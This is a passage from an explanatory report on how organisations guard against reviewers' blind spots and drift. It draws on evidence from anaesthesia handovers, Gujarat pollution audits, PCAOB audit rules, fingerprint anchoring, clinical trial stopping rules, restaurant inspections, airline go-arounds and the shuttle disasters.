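Averages hide another weakness of long service. A reviewer who misses a fault in the first year because they don't understand a certain type of contract will probably miss it in the second year as well. For the reviewer with the ordinary handover, the chance of missing the same lasting problem five years running is therefore far higher than the 0.7 percent it would be if each year's review were independent (0.50 × 0.38 × 0.32 × 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.007).

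In an extreme, invented case, each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of being able to see a particular problem. Reviewers who can see it always find it, and the rest never do. One reviewer then catches the problem 60 percent of the time, whether they stay for two years or 20. Two reviewers in turn both miss it 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so at least one catches it 84 percent of the time. A third reviewer raises that to about 94 percent.

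The improvement depends on the reviewers having independent blind spots. Two partners who trained at the same firm and use the same checklist are likely to overlook the same things. If the second can see only 30 percent of the problems the first can't, the two together catch 72 percent. If their blind spots are identical, they catch the same 60 percent as the first alone. An organisation choosing a successor should therefore look for someone with different training or methods, even if a close colleague of the outgoing reviewer would learn the work faster.

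Blind spots are also a reason for a shorter interval when a problem keeps growing, like the estimate that rises by 4 percent a year. If the current reviewer can't see the problem, a shorter interval gives it less time to grow before someone else has a chance to find it.

### Handovers in the operating theatre

Hospitals face the same trade-off within a single day. During a long operation, one anaesthetist may hand the patient over to another, who is less tired and may notice a mistake but doesn't know everything that has happened. In 1982 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues studied incidents linked to these handovers. According to Cooper and Kamdar, poor handovers had led to wrong drugs or doses, low blood volume and a switch to a technique that was unsafe for the patient. But the incoming anaesthetist sometimes found a problem that the first had missed.

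A collection of incidents shows that handovers can both cause errors and reveal them. It can't show which happens more often, because nobody reports a handover if nothing goes wrong after it. Later researchers therefore compared patients who had a handover with patients who did not. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) brings together 13 such studies and one randomised trial. The table shows some of the results it lists. In the last column, a range that includes zero means the difference could be due to chance.

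| Patients | Number | Outcome | Change linked to a handover (likely range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cardiac surgery, Cleveland Clinic | 135,810 | Death or serious complication in hospital | +5% to +10% in the odds |
| Non-cardiac surgery, another American hospital | 121,077 | Death or complication | +5% to +12% in the odds |
| Inpatient surgery, American hospital | 140,754 | Death or serious complication in hospital | −10% to +2% in the odds |
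| Children's surgery, American hospital | 78,321 | Death or serious complication within 30 days | −25% to +13% in the odds |
| Heart surgery, Ontario | 102,156 | Death within 30 days | +25% to +81% in the risk |
| Major surgery, Germany (randomised trial) | 1,772 | Death, readmission or serious complication within 30 days | −28% to +10% in the odds |

In the Cleveland study, *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* (2014), Saager, Hesler and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of patients without a handover died or had a serious complication in hospital, against 21.2 percent of those with four or more. This raw comparison is misleading because long and difficult operations involve more handovers and are also more dangerous. After adjusting for the length and type of operation and the patient's health, the researchers found that each handover raised the odds of death or a serious complication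 by about 8 percent. On that estimate, four handovers would raise the risk from 8.8 percent to only about 11.6 percent.

Even among the adjusted studies, estimates of how much harm a handover does differ widely. Saager and colleagues' estimate implies one more harmed patient for every 125 to 250 handovers. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* reports that Jones and colleagues (2018) found one for every 15 in a study of major surgery in Ontario. Jones and colleagues also counted readmissions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An operation that is going badly is more likely to run past the end of a shift, and hospital records may not include everything that made it difficult.

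Zou and colleagues combine eight of the studies and report that handovers raise the risk of death or serious complications by 44 percent. That average looks much too high given the adjusted results in their own table, where the main result for six of the eight studies lies between an 11 percent fall and a 9 percent rise in the odds. The individual results also differ by far more than chance would explain, so any single average is a poor guide.

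The German trial, which Meersch and colleagues published in 2022, assigned patients to have a handover or not at random, so the difficulty of an operation did not affect who had one. Patients who had a handover did no worse than the others. This makes a 44 percent increase in harm unlikely, at least in hospitals like those in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out the 8 percent increase found in Cleveland. The trial also does not show that a fresh anaesthetist improves care.

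Short breaks may be safer than permanent changes. In the American study of 140,754 patients, the odds of death or a serious complication were about 7 percent lower when another anaesthetist took over briefly and the original one returned. The patient gets a second look without losing the person who knows the case. Staff may have taken breaks mainly during calm operations, though, so the breaks may not have caused the difference. Still, other kinds of organisation could easily copy the idea by having someone else do one round of reviews while the regular reviewer is away.

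An anaesthetist has known the patient for only a few hours and does not have years of approvals to defend. These studies are therefore better evidence of the knowledge lost in a change than of the benefit of ending a long relationship. The Cleveland Clinic had no formal handover procedure at the time, and Saager and colleagues suggest that one might have reduced or even removed the harm.

### Replacing people one at a time

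A team can replace all its members at once or stagger the changes. Suppose three reviewers each serve for six years and one leaves every two years. Each newcomer then joins two colleagues, one who has served for two years and one who has served for four. The team always has at least two people who have had two years or more to learn the work, and nobody stays for more than six years.

Replacing the whole team at once gives a cleaner break than staggering the changes, but more can go wrong in the first year, as the record of new American audit teams suggests. Staggering is better when a mistake in a single year could be disastrous, while complete replacement makes more sense when there is reason to suspect the whole team.

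A staggered team can pass on its blind spots indefinitely. Each newcomer learns what counts as normal from the two remaining colleagues and later teaches it to the next newcomer. After six years, the team may still apply the original reviewers' standards even though all of those reviewers have left. To prevent this, the team can choose a few important judgements that the remaining colleagues have already approved and ask each newcomer to work them out alone from the original evidence.

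### Overlap and cooling-off

The outgoing reviewer can help most by staying available after the newcomer starts. GAO found that large audit firms saw more value in access to the previous team and its papers than in doing extra checks of their own during the early years. But the long introductions that American audit firms arrange before a change of partner may teach the successor to accept old judgements. It is better for the newcomer to make a first pass alone, then spend a week or two with the predecessor, asking about whatever looked wrong or made no sense.

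An audit firm that has just lost a client has little reason to spend time helping a competitor. The company should write this help into the contract when it first appoints the firm, specifying the number of hours and naming the senior staff who will provide it. The contract can also require those people to stay on the audit until the end, so the firm doesn't move its best staff elsewhere in the final year.

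A cooling-off period should last at least as long as a normal term. If a reviewer serves for five years and may return after two, the successor can end up as a stand-in who leaves just after learning the work. The successor may also hesitate to criticise the decisions of someone they expect back soon.

Even with a long cooling-off period, two people can take turns indefinitely. With five-year terms and five-year absences, reviewers A and B can share the job for 30 years. In the blind-spot example, they would catch at most 84 percent of lasting problems over that period, because a returning reviewer still can't see the problems they missed before. A small organisation with only two qualified people should occasionally bring in a third from elsewhere, even if only for one round.

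### What to pass on and when

The outgoing reviewer should prepare two files, one of facts and one of conclusions. The newcomer gets the facts at once but sees the conclusions only after writing down their own view.

| Pass on at once | Hold back until the newcomer has recorded a view |
|---|---|
| Contracts, a list of sites and a description of the systems | Which estimates the predecessor considered reasonable |
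| The original figures for every year | The explanations the predecessor accepted for changes |
| Which tests the predecessor carried out, and what nobody has examined | Which areas the predecessor considered low-risk |
| Confirmed errors and what the client did about them | The predecessor's opinion of individual managers |
| Anything that could soon cause serious harm | The predecessor's overall verdict |

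Cooper and Kamdar discuss an accident that shows why the last item in the left-hand column matters even when it includes the predecessor's judgement. An anaesthetist tried to remove a drain from a patient's spine, but the thin tube only stretched. A neurosurgeon advised trying again under general anaesthetic, and both doctors wrote this in the patient's notes. The next day the operation was delayed until evening, when another anaesthetist came on duty and offered to take the case. The head anaesthetist agreed without mentioning the plan, and the newcomer didn't read the notes. She pulled at the drain while the patient was awake, and it broke, leaving a piece in the spine that a surgeon had to remove.

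Waiting for the newcomer to form an independent view would have been dangerous here, because they needed to know immediately that the tube had stretched and that the patient should be asleep. A reviewer of accounts or safety records can usually wait a few days for the predecessor's opinions without putting anyone at risk.

Checklists help people hand over facts. Lorinc and Henson (2017), in *All Handoffs Are Not the Same*, cite a study in which an electronic checklist helped anaesthetists pass on critical information during operations and remember it. MPOG, a network of hospitals that share anaesthesia records, sets a target of using a checklist in 90 percent of cases where one anaesthetist permanently replaces another during surgery. But a checklist covers only what its designers thought of. Cooper and Kamdar recommend that the newcomer also ask whether anything about the patient or the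 procedure is unusual, which can bring out knowledge that nobody has written down.

There is less evidence on when to reveal the predecessor's conclusions. In 2010, Cooper and Kamdar were still asking whether the outgoing person should speak first or the newcomer should begin by going through a list and asking questions. The case for waiting is that a newcomer who has read the predecessor's explanation may stop looking for another, and would then be more likely to miss what the predecessor missed.

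The newcomer should date and sign a short note on the largest judgements before opening the second file. The two reviewers can then go through each disagreement while someone from outside the team records how they settled it and on what evidence. If ten handovers in a row produce no disagreement, the dates on the notes will show whether the newcomers reached their views before seeing that file.

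## Bringing in an outside reviewer

Rotation takes the work away from someone who knows it. Adding an outside reviewer while keeping the familiar one loses less knowledge, but a client can mislead or pressure an outsider. How much the outsider adds depends on who appoints and pays them, what they see first, how deeply they check, who hears their findings, and whether they can stop the work.

### Who appoints and pays: pollution audits in Gujarat

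The best evidence on how reviewers should be appointed and paid comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

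In practice, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The three-year limit had not solved the problem, presumably because the next audit firm also needed the plants' business.

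Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
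- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants audited under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' figures with these checks. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

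| Measure | Ordinary system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting of all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to be legal but not low enough to attract attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

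Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the improvement doesn't depend on the new system attracting more honest firms. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain it, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the average fee rose by only about 21,000.

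The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the pay incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would win business even if somebody checked its readings. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report.

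Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the ordinary system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the ordinary system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

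These auditors filed false reports, which is a different problem from failing to notice a gradual change. But an outside reviewer who notices drift also has a reason not to report it if the client decides whether to hire them again.

### The American rule on outside evaluators

US regulators recently dropped a rule on outside evaluators, partly because the firms under review would have appointed and paid them. The rule was part of QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard for quality control at audit firms. Each firm must judge every year whether its quality controls work. A firm that audits more than 100 listed companies would also have needed at least one independent person to evaluate the main judgements behind that conclusion. The evaluator would not have re-examined any company's accounts.

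*Inviting Broader Stakeholder Perspectives on Proposed Amendments to QC 1000*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, traces the idea of giving outsiders a role in running audit firms back at least to 2008, when a US Treasury committee suggested exploring full votes for independent members of firms' boards. In 2022 the PCAOB proposed an oversight group with at least one independent member. By the time it adopted the standard in May 2024, this group had become the outside evaluator.

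The SEC has to approve the PCAOB's standards, and it approved this one by three votes to two in September 2024, as GRIP's *SEC approves new PCAOB Quality Control Standard QC 1000* reports. A dissenting commissioner objected that the rule left important questions about the evaluator unanswered, such as what procedures the evaluator should follow and what would happen if the evaluator and the firm disagreed.

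The requirement for an outside evaluator never took effect. In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the whole standard by a year, to 15 December 2026. *PCAOB Proposes Rollbacks to Quality Control Standard Amid Audit Firm Pushback* (Ho, 2026) reports that the board voted unanimously on 9 June 2026 to seek comments on removing the evaluator. On 9 September the board announced that it had rescinded the requirement, subject to the SEC's approval (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the change on 2 November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (Prickett, 2026) confirms that the rest of the standard still takes effect on 15 December. American law therefore doesn't require an outside evaluator, and there is no record of what one would have achieved under the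 rule.

Audit firms wanted the requirement removed, and some told the PCAOB that they had trouble finding qualified people. Their association, the CAQ, supported the removal in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on QC 1000 Targeted Amendments* (2026), warning that unclear or impractical rules can take resources away from work that improves audits.

In *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Ho reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, gave a different reason. The audit firm would choose, pay and assess the evaluator and could remove them, so the evaluator might put the relationship with the firm ahead of investors' interests. Logothetis said a real safeguard would require someone independent to control the evaluator's appointment, pay and removal, which would be difficult to arrange at private firms. Firms and investors could still pay for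 an outside review if they thought it worthwhile.

Members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. They argued that the PCAOB had overlooked growing private equity investment in audit firms, which might make an outsider more valuable. They also thought the PCAOB had exaggerated the cost by basing it partly on the pay of directors at large listed companies, who do a much bigger job.

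The board also considered keeping the rule for the five firms that each audit more than 500 listed companies. Those firms' clients make up about 98 percent of the value of the American stock market. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments as a whole but was disappointed that the board had dropped the rule entirely. He doubted the cost would be significant for the five largest firms, and thought neither side could measure the costs and benefits with much confidence.

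Logothetis's objection fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors hired by the plants gave the regulator reports that suited the plants. But false reports fell sharply once someone else appointed and paid the auditors, so the objection is at least as good a reason to make the evaluator more independent as it is to have no evaluator. An organisation that can't let a regulator appoint the reviewer can have its independent directors do it. It can also agree the fee in advance and offer a single fixed term, so that the reviewer has no reason to seek a renewal by pleasing the organisation.

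### What the reviewer sees first

A blind reviewer judges the evidence before learning the first reviewer's conclusion, while an informed reviewer knows it from the start. Informed review is quicker, but the reviewer may anchor on that conclusion and adjust too little.

In 2004, an FBI fingerprint examiner wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Two more FBI examiners, who knew of the match when they checked it, agreed. A court-appointed independent expert also agreed. He had no stake in the FBI's earlier work, but he knew its conclusion before starting. The Spanish police then matched the print to another man.

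Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the case in a small experiment, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match some years before, and said, falsely, that it was the pair the FBI had got wrong. Only one expert still called it a match. Three said it was not, and one couldn't decide. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but the prints had not changed, so something else must have changed the four experts' answers.

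Anchoring can make an outside review much less effective. Suppose a familiar reviewer has wrongly passed 100 files, and an outsider who didn't know the first verdict would object to 60 of them. If hearing that verdict leads the outsider to drop half of those objections, the review catches only 30 of the faulty files and costs nearly as much.

Blind review also produces false alarms. An outsider who doesn't know that a company sold a factory in March may wonder why its sales fell in April. As in a handover, the outsider should record a first view before reading the explanation from the reviewer who knows the case, then withdraw any objections the explanation answers.

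### A second reading in labour wards

Some labour wards use a practice called "fresh eyes" to catch gradual changes over a few hours. A cardiotocograph records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions as a continuous trace. A midwife who has watched the trace all day may miss a slow deterioration because each stretch looks much like the one before, so another midwife or a doctor also reads it. In 2022 NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommended that a second clinician review every hourly assessment in person before the next one is due.

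There is little direct evidence that having a second person read the fetal heart trace prevents harm. Hospitals have mostly checked whether staff do the second reading, not whether it leads to more healthy births. The closest large test, the INFANT trial published in *The Lancet* in 2017, used software as the second reader. It included about 46,000 women in Britain and Ireland whose babies had continuous heart monitoring during labor. For half of them, the software also analyzed the trace and alerted staff to possible problems. In each group, about 0.7 percent of babies died or had another seriously poor outcome.

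Software doesn't get tired or used to a patient, so the result suggests that noticing a worrying trace may not be the main difficulty. Staff also have to agree on what it means and act in time. A human second reading might still help, because a colleague can examine the mother, question the midwife and call a doctor.

The second person to read a fetal heart trace often hears the midwife's opinion first. A ward could make the check more independent by asking the second reader to classify the trace before hearing it. The reader would still need facts such as the stage of labour and whether the mother has a fever, because these affect what the trace means. If the reader and the midwife disagree, someone more senior should decide at once.

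### How deep the check goes

A second partner reviews each audit of an American listed company, discussing the main judgements with the audit team and reading the documents supporting them. The firm can't issue its opinion without this partner's approval, and the partner must withhold approval if they know of a significant deficiency in the audit. A former lead partner normally has to wait two years before reviewing the same client's audit. The reviewing partner can therefore block the opinion but has only limited independence, since they usually belong to the same firm and share in its profits.

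The effect of this review is hard to measure because almost no similar audits go without one. Inspection results show that it misses a lot. The dissenting SEC statement cites a PCAOB report that 46 percent of the audits inspected in 2023 had at least one deficiency of the most serious type, meaning that the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. A second partner had already reviewed those audits. The figure probably overstates the failure rate across all audits, because inspectors tend to choose risky ones. It also doesn't count the errors that reviewing partners caught before the firms issued their opinions.

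How much a reviewer can find depends on the time available. The median audit in Gipper and colleagues' American study took 6,530 hours, so a reviewer who spends 65 hours on it works about 1 percent as long as the team did. A reviewer who spends those hours reading the team's summaries will mostly see the evidence the team thought important. It is usually better to recalculate two or three large estimates from contracts, bank records and other original documents. The reviewer should choose the estimates, since a team asked to suggest examples may offer its best work.

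Random checks, like those in Gujarat, are better at catching repeated faults than a single one. If someone checks 20 percent of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection. An auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11 percent chance (0.8^10). The reviewer should check every item where a single error could ruin a company or kill someone, and sample the rest.

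### Who hears the findings and who can stop the work

If a reviewer reports only to the managers of the work, the reviewer may find a problem and nothing may change. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended giving an independent group much more power than such a reviewer has.

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to strike the shuttle, but managers had grown used to such strikes. Investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Each safe landing made it easier for managers to treat the damage as a repair job rather than a danger to the crew.

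NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The programme could also waive its own technical requirements while under pressure to launch on time. In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for costs or schedules. Only this authority would grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

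Such independence can help objections reach the person in charge even when the reviewers don't have the last word. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because parts of its fuel tank might still shed foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard their objections before the launch, overruled them and took responsibility for doing so. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight can't show that the risk was acceptable.

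A reviewer with the power to stop work has a reason to use it too often if they will be blamed for an accident but not for a delay. Managers may respond by hiding problems or choosing a more agreeable reviewer. Limiting the power to a short list of serious matters helps, as does having someone senior settle disputes quickly.

Many reviewers can only advise, as is usual for the committees that monitor clinical trials. These reviewers should report directly to someone above the managers whose work they review, such as the board of directors. Anyone who rejects a serious finding should sign a written explanation. The reviewer should also see the final report before publication, in case managers have softened the wording.

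### How to tell when outside review is failing

The clearest sign of anchoring is that the outsider almost always agrees with the familiar reviewer and gives the same reasons. This could also mean that the work is sound, so a test is worth running. The outsider receives 100 past cases, 50 chosen at random with the first verdict attached and the other 50 without it. If the outsider objects to 12 of the blind cases but only 3 of the others, the first verdict is probably influencing the outsider.

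If an outside reviewer has too little time, the working papers will usually show it. They may contain questions about the summary but no requests for original documents, or show that the reviewer did most of the work in the two days before a deadline. Another sign is that the reviewer's hours stay the same when the organisation doubles in size or buys a complicated business. Asking reviewers what they had to leave out is more useful than asking whether they had enough time, because few people want to admit signing something they hadn't properly checked.

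When nobody acts on the findings, the same problems appear in one report after another. In Gujarat, the regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory look because it didn't trust the figures. Industry went to court to end the audits, partly on the grounds that the regulator didn't follow them up. An organisation can check its own record by looking for evidence that it fixed each serious finding from two years ago. If a manager has marked 30 findings as closed but only 10 led to a visible change, replacing the reviewer won't help.

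An outside reviewer who keeps coming back can also become too familiar with the work. In *The Impact of Continuity on Concurring Partner Reviews* (2005), Favere-Marchesi and Emby asked audit partners to play the reviewing partner in an invented case about an asset that might have lost value. Partners playing a new reviewer were more likely to conclude that the asset had lost value than partners playing a reviewer continuing from earlier years. An invented case can't reproduce years of working together, but the result suggests that the second reviewer needs a fixed term too.

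Two people who regularly review each other's work have a further reason to be lenient, since each will soon need the other's approval. This can happen when the same two midwives check each other's traces all night, or when two departments exchange auditors every year. Changing the pairs makes favours harder to return. The outside reviewer and the familiar one should leave at different times, so that one of them always knows the work.

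## Setting limits and checklists in advance

A bright line, or fixed limit, changes when the work is judged rather than who judges it, as changing or adding a reviewer would. People decide what is acceptable before they have a deadline to meet or an earlier approval to defend, and the reviewer later only has to check which side of the limit the work falls on. With a checklist, people also decide in advance what the reviewer must look at.

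### How to write a bright line

A usable bright line has five parts: a measurable quantity, a threshold, the action required when the threshold is crossed, the person who may waive the rule, and a record of every waiver. Many workplace rules have none of these. Suppose a food factory tells its staff to "clean the machines thoroughly between batches and raise any concerns". A crew that cleans for two minutes less each season never clearly breaks this rule. The table shows a stricter version, with invented figures.

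| Part | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Food residue on swabs that a laboratory technician takes from the same five points after every clean |
| Threshold | More than 10 units on any swab |
| Action | The next batch does not start until the crew has cleaned again and all five points pass |
| Waiver | Only the head of quality may waive the rule, in writing and for one batch at a time |
| Record | The board receives every waiver each month, with the reading and the reason; after a third waiver in a year, production stops until the board has reviewed the rule |

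The crew should not choose where to swab, because they could pick the cleanest spots. The rule should not tell a manager to "consider" a high reading, because the manager would then have to make the same judgement again, this time with a customer waiting. The head of quality should not earn a bonus for output. The threshold should be well below the level that makes people ill, so that there is time to act.

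### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials have some of the most carefully designed limits of this kind. During a large trial, a monitoring committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing, which the doctors and the sponsor usually don't, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guideline *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises that members have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their committee fee. People with known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The committee should agree a written charter before it sees any results, and ideally before the first patient joins.

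The charter includes a statistical limit for stopping early. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time (p < 0.05). A useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, and each further test raises the chance that it passes at least one. If five tests used separate groups of patients, that chance would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). In a real trial, each test includes the patients from earlier ones, so the results overlap and the chance is lower, about 14 percent for five evenly spaced tests. In simulations from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, it was above 8 percent for two tests and above 11 percent for four.

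In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulate a trial in which the treatment does nothing and the true recovery rate is 30 percent in both groups. With 143 patients in each group, 45 have recovered in one and 29 in the other. This gives p = 0.042, so a committee using the ordinary threshold would stop the trial and announce a success. With one patient fewer in each group, the result is not significant. By the end of the trial, with about 355 patients in each group, the gap is 16 recoveries and p = 0.212, which is no evidence of an effect.

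Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each look to keep the chance of a false success over the whole trial at about 5 percent. The table shows three common ways to do this for five evenly spaced looks.

| Method | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 each time | 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 each time | 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Extremely small at first, then rising | About 0.04 |

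Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but a final result of p = 0.03 no longer counts as a success. Under the O'Brien-Fleming limits, stopping while there are few patients requires very strong evidence, and the final test is almost unchanged. In the A/B testing simulations, adding one early look with these limits raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 to between 502 and 519.

A Brazilian trial of an operation to remove blood clots after a stroke set its stopping limits in advance. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and to analyse the results after 25, 50 and 75 percent of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. The p-value limit for the first analysis was 0.0125. With 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, and the trial stopped on the committee's recommendation. By then 221 patients had enrolled, and including all of them hardly changed the estimated benefit.

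Committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They may also override a limit, and Ciolino and colleagues advise them to treat the limits as one piece of evidence among others. This discretion is less dangerous than in most workplaces, because the members have little to gain from the trial continuing and agreed on the limits before seeing any results. Under the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should explain their interim analyses and stopping rules when they publish, so readers can check whether the committee followed the rules.

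Repeated looks cause the same problem for anyone who monitors a figure that varies. Suppose a hospital investigates whenever its monthly error rate is so high that chance would produce it only 5 percent of the time. Even if nothing is wrong, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms. Lowering the 5 percent threshold to 0.43 percent would bring the yearly chance back to 5 percent, but the hospital would miss smaller real increases. Keeping the original threshold but waiting for two high months in a row would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to under 3 percent and delay the response by a month.

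### A checklist for Florida's inspectors

A checklist can remind reviewers of things they have stopped looking for. Until late 2003, Florida's restaurant inspectors used a two-page paper form with 55 broad categories. The state then introduced a hand-held computer that reminded them of about 1,000 specific violations. Separately from their work on sending a different inspector, Jin and Lee (2013) studied 290,179 inspections by 271 inspectors in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* to see what difference the computer made.

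They compared visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant. The first time the inspector brought the device, the number of reported violations rose by 11.3 percent. Restaurants mostly had no warning, so the extra violations had probably gone unreported on earlier visits. The state does not seem to have sent the device to dirty restaurants first. Most inspectors in a district received it on the same day, technical faults later forced some back to paper temporarily, and a restaurant's previous record had little effect on whether the inspector used it.

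The results suggest that the reminders themselves made the difference. The device had no reliable effect in categories with fewer than ten specific violations, and its effect was largest in categories with 20 or more, where an inspector working from memory would overlook the most. The effect was about the same for critical and non-critical violations. The 11 percent increase is also close to what a new inspector adds, so the agency can get a similar gain while keeping an inspector who knows the kitchen.

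The increase didn't last. Each earlier visit with the device lowered the number of reported violations by about 5 percent, and after 2006 inspectors with the device reported no more than those with paper forms. Jin and Lee think restaurants cleaned up because they expected closer inspections, but treat the 5 percent as an upper limit on that effect because inspectors may also have made less effort. The number would also fall if inspectors had learned to tap past the reminders.

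Data on food poisoning give some support to the idea that kitchens improved. In an average 15-day period, a Florida county had a 4.5 percent chance of an outbreak linked to a restaurant. Moving entirely from paper to the device was associated with a 1.2 percentage point fall in that chance, although the estimate is only significant at the 10 percent level. An agency that introduces a checklist could distinguish between the two explanations by occasionally sending a second inspector to repeat an inspection, or by reordering the items to see whether the findings change.

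### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airline pilots have a clear limit that they usually ignore. By a set height, often 500 or 1,000 feet, the aircraft should be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and the pilots should climb away and try again, a maneuver called a go-around. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and pilots abandon only about 3 percent of those.

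The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) used more recent American flight records and safety reports, from 2015 to 2018, and again found that pilots abandoned 3 percent of unstable approaches. They abandoned only 16 percent of the worst ones.

The rule on unstable approaches specifies a measurable quantity, a threshold and a required action, but pilots in effect waive it within seconds, and often nobody counts the waivers. A Flight Safety Foundation project found that managers were often unaware of how rarely their pilots complied. In a discussion the Foundation reported, participants said that every safe landing from an unstable approach reinforces the habit.

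Pilots also reasonably object to the rule because an aircraft that is slightly too fast at 500 feet may be at the right speed by 200, and a go-around has its own risks. Air Canada's slides *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* report that one in ten go-arounds has a problem. People may lose respect for a limit that requires them to take a risky action too early.

Air Canada therefore separated the target from the limit. Pilots still aim to be stable by 500 feet, but they have until 200 feet to correct the approach before they must abandon it. The airline reports a 74 percent fall in unstable approaches that continued to a landing, although its rates, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later, give a fall of 67 percent. Some of the fall could come from the new definition, since an approach that becomes stable at 300 feet may no longer count as a breach.

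Other measures suggest that flying did improve. The rate of aircraft well above the correct path between 1,000 and 200 feet fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and that of landings at high speed fell from 1.58 to 0.31. Neither measure seems to depend on where the airline set the new limit. But the airline made the change during the pandemic, when there was less traffic, and introduced new procedures at the same time, so its figures can't show how much the 200-foot limit contributed.

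### Challenger's waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA had known for years that hot gas could damage these seals. After a flight in April 1985 on which gas burned through a main seal, it imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The booster project's manager could waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's last.

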